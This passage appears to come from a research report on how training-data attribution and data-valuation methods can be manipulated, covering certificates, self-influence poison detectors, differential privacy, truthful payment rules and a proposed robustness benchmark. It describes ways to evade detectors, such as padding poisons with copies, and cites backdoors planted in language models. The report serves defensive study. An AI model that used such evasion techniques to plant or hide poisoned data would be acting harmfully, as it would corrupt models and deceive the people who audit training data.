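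An attacker who only has to keep an image looking the same has no reason to stay within that limit on feature changes. The Shadow and Outlier Attacks limited pixel changes, and a small pixel change can move an image far along a rare feature direction. A certificate against such attackers would also need a bound on how far a pixel change can move the features, which Li and colleagues don't provide.

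The full proof assumes that the scored example and the test example stay fixed while the other data change, but providers who inflate a score usually alter the scored example itself. It also assumes that the network's features stay fixed, although retraining would change them. The proof further assumes that no new example is more extreme than any already in the training set, a condition an attacker could easily violate.

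The text gives no radius for the 68.7%, but the formulas limit how large it could have been. Call an example's Natural distance from zero its length, and let M be the greatest length in the training set. Natural W-TRAK gives the range

score ± 2 · r · M · (length of test example) · (length of training example)

A TRAK score can't be larger than the product of the two lengths. Once r reaches 1/(2M), this means every range includes zero, so all the ranges overlap and no pair is certified. The reported L of 1.01 million implies that M was at least 71, so r must have been below about 0.007. With 50,000 images, that allows a total movement of about 350, enough to move fewer than five images by 71 each. The certificate may therefore cover the replacement of only a few images.

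This calculation leaves out test examples that are very unlike the training data. For those, Li and colleagues cap the length in the formula, which makes the range narrower than the theorem requires, so the guarantee no longer applies. The cap is therefore not conservative, although they describe it that way.

### From an upper bound to a detector

Self-influence is the square of an example's length. Li and colleagues prove that L is at most 2M times the lengths of the test and training examples. They then state that L is proportional to the training example's length and, in the abstract, that self-influence equals L. Neither claim follows from an upper bound, and this bound contains the square root of self-influence rather than self-influence itself.

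The first claim is still roughly right. If the other data could lie anywhere within a distance M of zero, the true value of L would always be at least half the bound, so for a given test example it would grow roughly with the training example's length. But real images may not fill that region. The largest possible score also grows with length, so an example with high self-influence can have a wider range without being more likely to change rank.

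The theorem doesn't involve labels, so the evidence linking self-influence to labeling errors comes from the experiment. Li and colleagues gave 5,000 of the 50,000 images random wrong labels. When each wrongly labeled image was paired with each correctly labeled one, the wrongly labeled image had higher self-influence in 97.0% of pairs. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence included 94.1% of the wrongly labeled images (about 4,700), along with about 5,300 correctly labeled ones.

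The paper defines the features as gradients of the network's output, but according to the appendix, the experiments used gradients of the loss. Loss gradients are large when the model's prediction doesn't match the label. Much of the detector's success may come from that mismatch, and ranking the images by loss alone would have shown how much the covariance matrix adds.

Random errors are a weak test of security because nobody chose them to escape the detector. An attacker could limit a poison's self-influence by adding copies of it. If an example appears k times among n training examples, its self-influence can't exceed n/k, because the copies raise the variance in their own direction. An image that appears 100 times among 50,000 is therefore limited to 500, however strange it looks, while the highest self-influence in this experiment must have been at least 5,000. Poisons that the model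 fits almost perfectly, such as the handwritten zeros labeled "airplane", would also tend to score low because of the low-loss penalty.

Deleting everything with high self-influence would also remove rare but useful data, such as the only photographs of an unusual dog breed. Li and colleagues found that removing the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 images didn't consistently lower accuracy, but overall accuracy could hide serious harm to a small group. Trimming unusual updates in federated learning similarly discarded mostly honest clients. Using self-influence to decide which images to inspect, or to correct influence estimates for leverage, is safer than deleting data automatically.

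### Limiting the effect of every example

A formal guarantee of stability, which Do and colleagues suggest as a protection, limits the real influence of every example. The notion of stability they use is equivalent to differential privacy. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set O of possible results, it requires

Pr[training on D gives a result in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a result in O] + δ

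A smaller ε means one example can change the result less, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The standard method, DP-SGD, shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise to each update.

The definition leads directly to a limit on the memorization score. If we ignore δ, the score can be at most

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The guarantee limits the score to 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.76 for ε = 2. Ten pseudoinverse images reached an average score of about 0.63 on handwritten digits, so a guarantee with ε = 2 wouldn't rule out that result even for a single image. The guarantee is also weaker for groups, because k examples together have a budget of k · ε. Ten examples at ε = 0.1 therefore have the same limit as one example at ε = 1, and a provider with thousands of songs faces practically no limit.

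*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Repeated sequences count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual effect of one sequence may be much smaller. The team prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorized continuations.

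VaultGemma was much less accurate than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of similar size. It scored 39.1% compared with 61.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, and 11.2% compared with 39.8% on the trivia test TriviaQA. The team says that VaultGemma performs similarly to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

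*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it fine-tuned the same model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, with and without differential privacy. At ε = 3, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 75.3% on the AG classification test and from 79.5% to 46.2% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Raising ε to 8 recovered only about two percentage points on each.

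A strong guarantee also leaves little to attribute, because it limits honest contributions as much as manipulation. Suppose ε = 0.1, so no example's memorization score can exceed 0.05. Distinguishing a score of 0.05 from zero could take around 800 models trained with the example and 800 without it. If real differences are all this small, a flat fee would be simpler and almost as accurate.

Private training limits retraining effects, but it doesn't limit attribution scores in the same way. The scorer uses the original training example as well as the trained model, so the privacy guarantee for the model doesn't cover the score. For example, a privately trained model may never learn an unusual image, so the image's loss stays high. TRAK could then give the image a large score even though its retraining effect is close to zero, which would increase the estimator error.

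*Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) examines what it would take to make the scores themselves private. Valuation conflicts with differential privacy because it has to detect the effect of a single record, which differential privacy has to hide. Influence functions are especially difficult to make private because the inverse Hessian magnifies the effect of rare examples. Damping and projection make the scores smoother in practice but don't guarantee a useful worst-case limit on how much one record can change them. Even if every gradient is clipped to a length of 1, multiplying it by the inverse Hessian with a damping constant of 0.0001 can produce a vector of length 10,000. Of the methods compared, only a nearest-neighbor method has a formal limit that doesn't depend on the dataset.

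They also distinguish between publishing all the scores and telling each owner only the score of their own record. The second option would suit royalty statements, but its privacy guarantee protects only the other records. An owner's score can still depend on the owner's data without limit, so the guarantee doesn't stop owners from inflating their own scores. *Data value estimation on private gradients* (2024) reports a method that preserves more of the signal and is better at finding corrupted labels under differential privacy, but better accuracy on private data doesn't show that the method resists an attacker.

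### Making honest cost reports pay

A payment rule can discourage lying even if the scores remain easy to manipulate. The copy-resistant rules do this for duplicates, and *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* extends the idea to near-duplicates by valuing clusters of related data instead of accounts. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) considers sellers who lie about their costs of sharing data, which could include collecting it or giving up privacy.

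The problem appears in a small version of their market, where a buyer wants to estimate a quantity whose true value is 1 and two sellers have each measured it exactly. The buyer adds the measurements with weights w₁ and w₂, so the squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². Supplying data with weight w costs a seller c · w², and the true c is 1 for both. The market sets the weights to minimize the squared error plus the reported costs. The next table shows how the first seller's profit depends on its reported c if the second seller reports its true c.

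| Reported c | Leave-one-out payment | Profit | VCG payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| 2 (false) | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.140 |

Under leave-one-out, a seller is paid for how much the buyer's error would rise without it. If the first seller exaggerates its cost, it gets a smaller weight and has lower expenses, while the other seller takes over some of the work. That extra work still raises the first seller's payment, and what it costs the other seller isn't deducted. As a result, the first seller's profit nearly doubles.

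The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment corrects this by subtracting the other sellers' costs. It equals the buyer's benefit minus those costs, less the same difference calculated with the seller absent. A seller's profit is then exactly what its presence adds to total welfare, and is greatest when the seller reports truthfully. However, the buyer pays more to get honest reports, giving the first seller twice as much as under leave-one-out.

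In Fan and colleagues' simulation, one buyer combined estimates from three sellers. A seller with a true cost of 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. The resulting inefficiency was modest, at 2% for leave-one-out and 8% for Shapley. The leave-one-out inefficiency is calculated from a report of 6, not 9, so one of those two figures is probably a misprint. Fan and colleagues also prove that the Myerson payment, which is a seller's reported cost plus a bonus, is the cheapest payment under which sellers report truthfully and don't lose money. In their market it equals the VCG payment if nothing restricts the choice of weights.

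These guarantees assume that the market knows how much each buyer values better performance and that only the sellers' costs are private. If buyers can also misreport, no payment rule can guarantee honesty, an efficient outcome, voluntary participation and a balanced budget all at once. The model also treats the data as fixed. A seller who alters its data to raise measured performance would earn more under VCG as well, so the rule protects the cost report but not the attribution score.

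### Detecting fabricated data through payments

*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) deals with contributors who invent data. A broker obtains data for buyers who want to estimate the mean of a normal distribution. The broker asks the cheapest contributor to collect all but one of the data points and the second cheapest to collect the last one. Each contributor's payment falls as the squared difference between their reported averages grows.

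The broker sets the size of this penalty so that skipping work doesn't pay. Suppose it requests N points at a cost of c each, and the contributor collects n and pads the rest without changing the average. Apart from a constant, the expected penalty plus the cost of collection is

c · (N² / n + n)

This total is lowest at n = N. For 100 requested points, it is 200c if the contributor collects all 100 and 250c if it collects 50, because an average of fewer points is noisier and tends to be further from the other contributor's average. The broker adds fixed amounts to the payments so that honest contributors don't lose money on average.

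Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, meaning it is each contributor's best choice if the others are honest. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule in this setting can make honest data collection the best choice regardless of what the others do. Two contributors who agree to report the same invented number would avoid a penalty because their reports would not differ, and a single owner with two accounts could do this alone.

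The rule also assumes that the variance and the costs are known and that everyone samples from the same distribution. Measurements of one physical quantity might share a distribution, but songs by different artists don't. If the broker compared a folk singer's catalog with a techno producer's, a real difference in style would look like fabrication.

### Misreporting while the scores are being computed

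Clients in federated learning can also lie, because computing Shapley values may require them to retrain on many subsets of their data, and the server can't see whether they use the subset it requested. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a client that uses more data than requested when a better model would raise its value, and spoils its data when a worse model would raise it. In tests with three clients, the attack increased the attacker's Shapley value by 106% to 210% on average.

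The alternative, Truth-Shapley, sets each client's total using only models trained on all of that client's data or none of it. The client then has no reason to sabotage a model trained on part of its data, because such models affect only how its total is divided among its own datasets. When a model is trained on all of the client's data, improving the model can only raise the client's total.

Truth-Shapley showed no change under attack because of how the experiment was designed. The simulated attacker could switch to its full data or spoil its data only when the formula rewarded doing so, and Truth-Shapley never rewards either. A different attack would be a more informative test.

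The proof assumes that clients believe their full, true data will produce the best model. Zheng and colleagues justify this by noting that the client already chose those data for training the main model. But a client that expects synthetic images to improve the model more has a reason to use them. In the latent optimization attack, such images raised the attacker's share in all nine tests. Truth-Shapley would treat them as part of the client's dataset and pay for any value they appeared to add.

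## How a benchmark should measure robustness to manipulation

Truth-Shapley passed its test because the simulated attacker had no way to benefit from it. Many other tests of attacks and defenses are hard to compare, because the team that proposes the attack or defense usually also chooses the data, the attacker's budget and the measure of success. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, models and measures that anyone can use to test a method, could help. Several attribution benchmarks exist, but they mostly measure accuracy on data that nobody has deliberately manipulated.

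### Why accuracy tests aren't enough

The case for testing attribution methods against manipulation rests on four premises:

1. People act on attribution scores.
2. People with a stake in the scores can change them.
3. They can do this without adding whatever the scores are supposed to reward.
4. Tests on unmanipulated data don't reveal how easily they can do it.

If all four hold for some use of a method, good accuracy on clean data isn't enough reason to rely on the method there. This doesn't apply to a researcher debugging a private dataset, since nobody has a reason to change those scores.

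Attribution scores already affect decisions about data, though hardly any money may have depended on them so far. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ranked all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a dataset for training language models to follow instructions, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20%, about 188,000 examples, and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated search for prompts that make a model misbehave, by up to 22%. Much of the removed data looked harmless, including failed tool calls, arithmetic problems told as stories, and plain coding tasks. A supplier paid for each example that stayed in the dataset would have had a strong interest in those scores.

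Attackers in published experiments may also know more than a real provider would. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) recommends making a valuation depend on something providers can't see, such as a held-out validation set, because they will optimize their data for any formula they can fully observe. Secrecy probably makes attacks harder, but the Shadow Attack in Wang and colleagues' experiments worked even though the dishonest provider never saw the test examples. It also worked when the shadow models had a slightly different architecture from the trainer's model. Uploading copies takes even less knowledge, and a trainer who computes the scores already has all the information.

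A higher score can be a fair reward for better data, as it may have been in some of Gao and colleagues' tests. Exact copies show that some attacks add nothing of value, but other cases are less clear. A benchmark should therefore measure the data's real contribution in every test instead of treating each rise in score as a fault.

An accurate but imperfect method still needs a separate robustness test, because an accuracy test averages the error over ordinary examples, while an attacker looks for the examples where the error is largest. The most serious objection, that accuracy makes a separate test unnecessary, holds only for a perfect method, whose scores always equal the retraining effect and so leave no error to exploit.

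Suppose a method's scores for 11,000 training examples follow a bell curve and match the retraining effects exactly, so a test before any attack gives a perfect result. An attacker then raises the scores of 100 examples by two standard deviations without changing their effects. The correlation between scores and effects over the whole dataset falls only from 1 to 0.98, which would still look excellent. But if the trainer pays for the top 100 examples, about 31 of them are now the attacker's, instead of one.

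### Scores that never change

A method that gives every training example the same score is perfectly robust to altered data, because no change to an example can move its scores, but it is useless for attribution. A benchmark that measured only stability would rank this method first, and would also favor methods whose scores depend only weakly on the training examples.

Adding noise to attribution scores can make them hard to manipulate but also uninformative. Fu and colleagues plotted the influence scores of 100 training examples for one validation example and found that most were close to zero, with a few extreme values. Noise scaled to the worst possible case would be larger than the scores themselves, so the published scores would barely depend on anyone's data. Dividing every score by 1,000 would also make a method look more robust if the benchmark measured how many points a score moves,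 even though the ranking would stay the same.

This problem also arises in feature attribution, which scores parts of an input, such as an image's pixels, instead of training examples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that a model may reach its most robust attributions only after its accuracy has collapsed to chance, so it reports accuracy beside robustness. A benchmark for training-data attribution should likewise report how well the scores match retraining on clean data, alongside robustness. It shouldn't average the two, because perfect stability could then offset a useless method's inaccuracy.

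The constant score still belongs in a benchmark as a baseline, because it corresponds to a flat fee for each upload. If a method isn't clearly more accurate than that baseline on clean data, its robustness hardly matters. A flat fee can also be manipulated. A provider with 100 of 11,000 uploads would receive 0.9% of the money, but could raise its share to 8.4% by uploading each file ten times.

### Scores that should change

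If an attacker makes the model depend more on a training example, an accurate attribution method has to give that example a higher score. A benchmark that counted this increase as a failure would favor methods that miss real influence, which would help attackers who plant harmful data.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) addresses a similar problem in feature attribution by comparing an input only with others that produce nearly the same model output, so a method isn't penalized for responding to a real change in the output. The equivalent for training data would be to test only manipulations that leave the retraining effect unchanged. This would be fair to accurate methods, but it would exclude any attack that also changes the model, including most poisoning. A more useful benchmark would let the effect change, measure that change by retraining, and compare it with the change in the score.

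That comparison shows whether the method failed, but not whether the attacker deserved the money, so a benchmark should report the attacker's financial gain separately from the method's error.

The comparison also requires agreement on what the scores should estimate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, distinguish three choices: the model behavior to explain, the change to the training data, and the process that turns this change into a new model, such as full retraining or a single update. They calculated the exact influences for a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, so the rankings contained no estimator error. Different choices still produced different rankings, and the ranking based on a single update was almost unrelated to the one based on giving an example slightly more weight and optimizing the model again.

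These choices also matter for large models. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in the language model Qwen3-8B and used TracIn to rank the training examples in several ways. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.481 when they traced the loss on the whole response and 0.872 when they traced the model's raw score for the attacker's answer. If a benchmark doesn't fix such choices before the attack, a mismatch between the score and the quantity chosen as the ground truth may look like an error caused by the attacker.

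### What existing benchmarks test

Older benchmarks rely on random errors. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) flipped the labels of 5% to 20% of the training examples, or added random noise to their features, and checked whether 11 valuation methods gave these examples low values. It included random values as a baseline and repeated each test 50 times, and a robustness benchmark should also do both. LAVA, a method based on the distance between datasets, was generally the best at finding noisy features but no better than the baseline at finding wrong labels. Someone who knew that a data market used LAVA could therefore choose the kind of bad data that it misses.

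*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses flipped labels, and compares scores with the results of retraining without single examples or on random subsets. Its tests cover images, text and music. On neural networks, none of the nine methods was better than random at predicting the effect of removing one example, although TRAK and several others were better than random on subsets. Measuring how much an attack changes a score isn't very informative if the score was almost unrelated to the example's effect before the attack. For neural networks, a benchmark should therefore mainly test groups of examples.

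Newer benchmarks include deliberately difficult data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into about 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.989 to 0.585 for a method that compares the model's internal states. The score for Wildguard, a classifier that judges the text without tracing its influence, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

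Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could only have learned these facts from the documents that state them. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK ranked fewer than 10% of them among its top 50. Recall fell almost to zero when the researchers added distractors, documents that imitated the format of the test questions but described an unrelated function. A keyword search stayed accurate throughout.

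A supplier could deliberately use the same techniques, by spreading a false fact over many paraphrases and adding decoys. But Yu and colleagues' distractors weren't designed against any particular attribution method. They may have had some real influence, because the model learned the question format from them, even though the benchmark counts them all as irrelevant. Retraining without the distractors would show how much of TRAK's apparent failure was an error.

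Yu and colleagues also improved the methods, and their changes show why attacks need to adapt. They scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of an average over all tokens, and removed the factor 1 − p from the gradients. In one test with distractors, these two changes raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1. Removing 1 − p should also weaken the Outlier Attack and reduce the low-loss penalty that hides some poisons. However, a provider who knew that only ten tokens counted could insert a few well-chosen phrases into an otherwise worthless text. A test with fixed distractors can't measure either effect.

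None of these benchmarks includes an attacker who chooses the data after learning which method is under test. Li and colleagues' backdoor test also lacks one, though it otherwise comes closest to a complete design. Its training data contained both poisons and harmless examples with the same trigger, and the researchers compared each method with random selection over three seeds. With TracIn and the better choice of behavior, poisons made up 84.3% of the top-ranked tenth of the training data. Removing that tenth and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. Only separate studies, such as Hammoudeh and Lowd's, test attackers who adapt to an attribution method, and each uses its own data and measures.

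### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is original to this report. It combines parts of the existing benchmarks with lessons from the published attacks, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Choose one use and one threat model. Royalties with a dishonest provider, audits of a trainer who computes its own scores, and searches for planted data each need a separate track.
2. State what the attacker knows and can spend, including the number of examples, the size of the changes, the number of queries and the computing time. If the attack has to preserve the model's accuracy, give the tolerance as a number.
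3. Fix the model output, the ground truth, the method's settings, and the payment rule or review budget.
4. Measure each method's accuracy on clean data, and compare it with constant and random scores.
5. Design a separate attack for each method, and give the attacker the code of the method and of any defense.
6. As a baseline, make random changes of the same size to the same examples.
7. As a second control, improve the examples honestly, for instance by correcting wrong labels, and check that the scores respond.
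8. Train models on the original data, on each altered version, and without the chosen examples, using the same random seeds for all of them.
9. Repeat the test at several budgets and publish all the results.

A benchmark needs separate tracks because a method can do well in one role and badly in another. The tests also differ, because the benchmark has to change the data to imitate a provider who alters photographs and the model to imitate a trainer who replaces it.

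Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between families of methods, which is a reason to adapt the attacks to each family. An attack on gradients may not affect a score based on overlapping words, so a benchmark that used only that attack would make the word-based method look robust, even if copying a few popular phrases could defeat it.

The benchmark should give attackers the same computing budget for every method and report the most successful attack on each. OpenDataVal and DATE-LM have public leaderboards where researchers can submit attribution results. A robustness leaderboard could also accept attacks, and lower a method's robustness score whenever someone submits a more successful attack on it.

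The number of seeds depends on the noise. Suppose we train two models with the same seed, one on the original data and one on the altered data, and the difference between their outputs has a standard deviation of σ from seed to seed. Averaging over m seeds gives a standard error of

σ / √m

Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the change an attack causes in the retraining effect takes 25 seeds if that change is σ and 100 seeds if it is σ/2.

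A benchmark should test several attack budgets because the most vulnerable method can change as the attacker gains resources. One method might resist ten altered images but fail with 100, while another gives the attacker a small gain at any budget. A market that limits each provider to ten uploads could reasonably choose a different method from one that accepts whole catalogs.

### Measures for payment and for tracing harm

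In the table, s₀ and s₁ are the scores before and after the attack, and e₀ and e₁ are the retraining effects.

| Measure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation ratio | s₁ / s₀ | How much more the attacker can earn |
| Excess inflation | (s₁ / s₀) / (e₁ / e₀) | Whether the score rose more than the real effect |
| Recall at a review budget | Harmful examples among the b highest-ranked / all harmful examples | How much planted data a reviewer finds |
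| Honest loss | (Payment before − payment after) / payment before | How much an honest contributor loses |
| Certified fraction | Rankings proved safe / all rankings compared | How many rankings no covered attack can reverse |

If the trainer pays by rank, the benchmark should calculate the inflation ratio from the attacker's compensation share instead of the score. The ratio is meaningless when the starting value is zero or negative, as the attacker's share was in most of Gao and colleagues' main tests. In those cases, the benchmark should report the difference between the starting and final values.

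Excess inflation is 1 if the score and the retraining effect grow by the same factor. A value above 1 means the attack made the method overstate the change, and a value below 1 means the method understated it. Because excess inflation is a ratio, it works even for methods whose scores have arbitrary units. If the score and the effect have the same units, the benchmark can also report the change in estimator error, (s₁ − s₀) − (e₁ − e₀), which is defined even when a starting value is zero.

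A benchmark should report recall together with the number of examples reviewed, because recall can't be interpreted without it. In Li and colleagues' search for 250 harmful examples with Llama 2, RepT's top 250 contained 98.8% of them on average, compared with 10% for influence functions. If only 100 examples had been reviewed, no method could have found more than 40%. The benchmark should also include retraining the model without the harmful examples the reviewer found and trying the attack again.

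The benchmark should report the largest loss to any honest contributor as well as the average loss, because an average can hide large individual losses. In one case that Gao and colleagues illustrate, most honest clients lost credit during the attack, while a few kept their share or gained slightly. Some of this loss may be fair, since exact scores would also move money toward data that had really become more influential. Recalculating the payments from the retraining effects would show how much of the loss comes from the method's errors.

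A benchmark that reports a certified fraction should state which changes the fraction covers and how large they can be. The fraction also depends on whether the benchmark counts scores or rankings. If a method always gives every example the same score, we can prove that no alteration will change any of the scores, so 100% of them are certified. But there are no rankings to certify, because no example ranks above another.

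### When the more stable method is worse

Suppose an attack raises an example's retraining effect from 2 to 7. Before the attack, two attribution methods and a constant score all give the correct value of 2.

| | Before | After | Inflation ratio | Excess inflation | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining effect | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Method A | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.14 | +1 |
| Method B | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.43 | −4 |
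| Constant score | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 | −5 |

The constant score looks most robust if we rank by the inflation ratio alone, followed by B and then A. Ranking by the size of the error reverses this order. The effect rose by 5, while A's score rose by 6, overstating the change by 20%, and B's score rose by only 1, missing 80% of it.

The result that matters for payment depends on what the scheme is supposed to reward. Suppose it pays one dollar per point. If the parties agreed to pay for influence, the correct payment after the attack is $7, so A overpays by $1 and B underpays by $4. If they agreed to pay for value to the buyer, and the attack added none, the correct payment is still $2, so A overpays by $6 and B by $1. In that case, the buyer has good reason to prefer B.

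But B may respond weakly to every change. Suppose an honest songwriter improves a recording, and its retraining effect and its value to the buyer both rise from 2 to 7. If B again gave a score of 3, the songwriter would receive $3 instead of $7. The protocol includes an honest improvement to detect this. A payment track should therefore report how much a method raises scores for manipulated data and how much it raises them for data that really improved. A buyer would want the first figure to be low and the second to be high, but no method that estimates influence alone can achieve this when both changes have the same retraining effect.

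B's result is worse for tracing harm. Suppose the example is a poison, and a reviewer has time to inspect every example with a score above 5. The poison's retraining effect is 7, so it should be inspected. The reviewer would find it with A, which gives it an 8, but not with B, which gives it a 3. A small overstatement mostly wastes some of the reviewer's time, but an understatement can leave the poison in the training data. The tracing track should therefore rank methods by recall and by the attack's success rate after cleanup, and shouldn't penalize them for large increases in the scores of harmful examples.

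### Retraining at the scale of language models

The number of training runs grows quickly. Consider a test with four attribution methods, five limits on the size of the changes, and ten seeds. For each seed, we need one model trained on the original data, one without the chosen examples, and one with the honest improvement. At each of the five limits, we also need a model for the random changes and one for each of the four attacks, or 25 models in all. The total is

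10 × (3 + 25) = 280 training runs

The test requires 280 training runs, excluding any models that the attackers train while planning. If each run takes five minutes, as it might for a small image network, the test takes about a day on one processor. If each run fine-tunes a language model for eight hours, the test takes about 93 days. Pretraining a large language model 280 times is infeasible.

Computing attribution scores takes much less computation than testing them by retraining. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 processors. For their retraining test, they used only three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and trained them for 16 updates on 512 sequences of 128 tokens. They then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time. To detect the small effect of removing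 one sequence, they had to switch off dropout, a source of randomness in training. On GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the best method's scores had a correlation of 0.845 with the retraining results. This doesn't show how accurate the scores would be after a full training run, or on the model with 110 billion parameters.

Benchmark designers have found several ways to save compute. In their test of pretraining data, Jiao and colleagues start from partly trained models and train them for only 200 more steps. Deng and colleagues provide trained models because some of their measures would otherwise require hundreds or thousands of training runs. Providing models would help less with testing attacks, since each new attack changes the data and so requires new models. Yu and colleagues' benchmark uses invented facts, which avoids some retraining because the source of each fact is known.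 But we can know where a fact came from without knowing how much each document affected the output, especially after an attacker has added paraphrases and decoys.

Small models can show that an attribution method has a weakness and help explain why. If an attack raises a score on a logistic regression while the retraining effect stays the same, the method has a flaw that its users need to rule out in larger models. A small test can also show that a score that looks manipulated reflects a real contribution. But a method that resists an attack on a small model may still fail on a large one.

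Even the ranking of methods can change with model size. In a separate test of finding harmful data, Li and colleagues compared methods on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Harmful examples made up 85.1% of the top 100 for the gradient method LESS on the smaller model, but 38.0% on the larger one. RepT's share fell only from 99.9% to 98.5%. In DATE-LM's easier filtering task, switching from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to an 8-billion-parameter one raised the result for a method that compares internal states from 0.759 to 0.989, but lowered the result for a simple gradient product from 0.550 to 0.371. Both tests used fixed datasets, so attackers who adapted to each model could have changed the results further.

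Some evidence also suggests that results from small models carry over to large ones. The pattern of agreement in Schoenegger and Roth's comparison was stable across models, so an attack that works on one gradient method in a small model is worth trying on related methods in a large one.

Retraining is more practical for a few large groups than for many small ones. Reddy and colleagues needed only one more training run per model to see how removing a fifth of Tulu 3 affected the model's safety. With a few runs, a similar test could compare models trained with a provider's original catalog, with a manipulated version of it, and without it. This would measure the provider's total contribution but couldn't divide it among individual songs.

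A practical benchmark could measure all the retraining effects on small models, test a few large groups of examples on medium-sized language models, and measure only the scores on the largest ones. On the largest models, it could still count paid places and planted examples among the top ranks, but it couldn't show how much of a rise in score was real influence. With each published result, researchers should report the sizes of the largest model they retrained and the largest model they scored.
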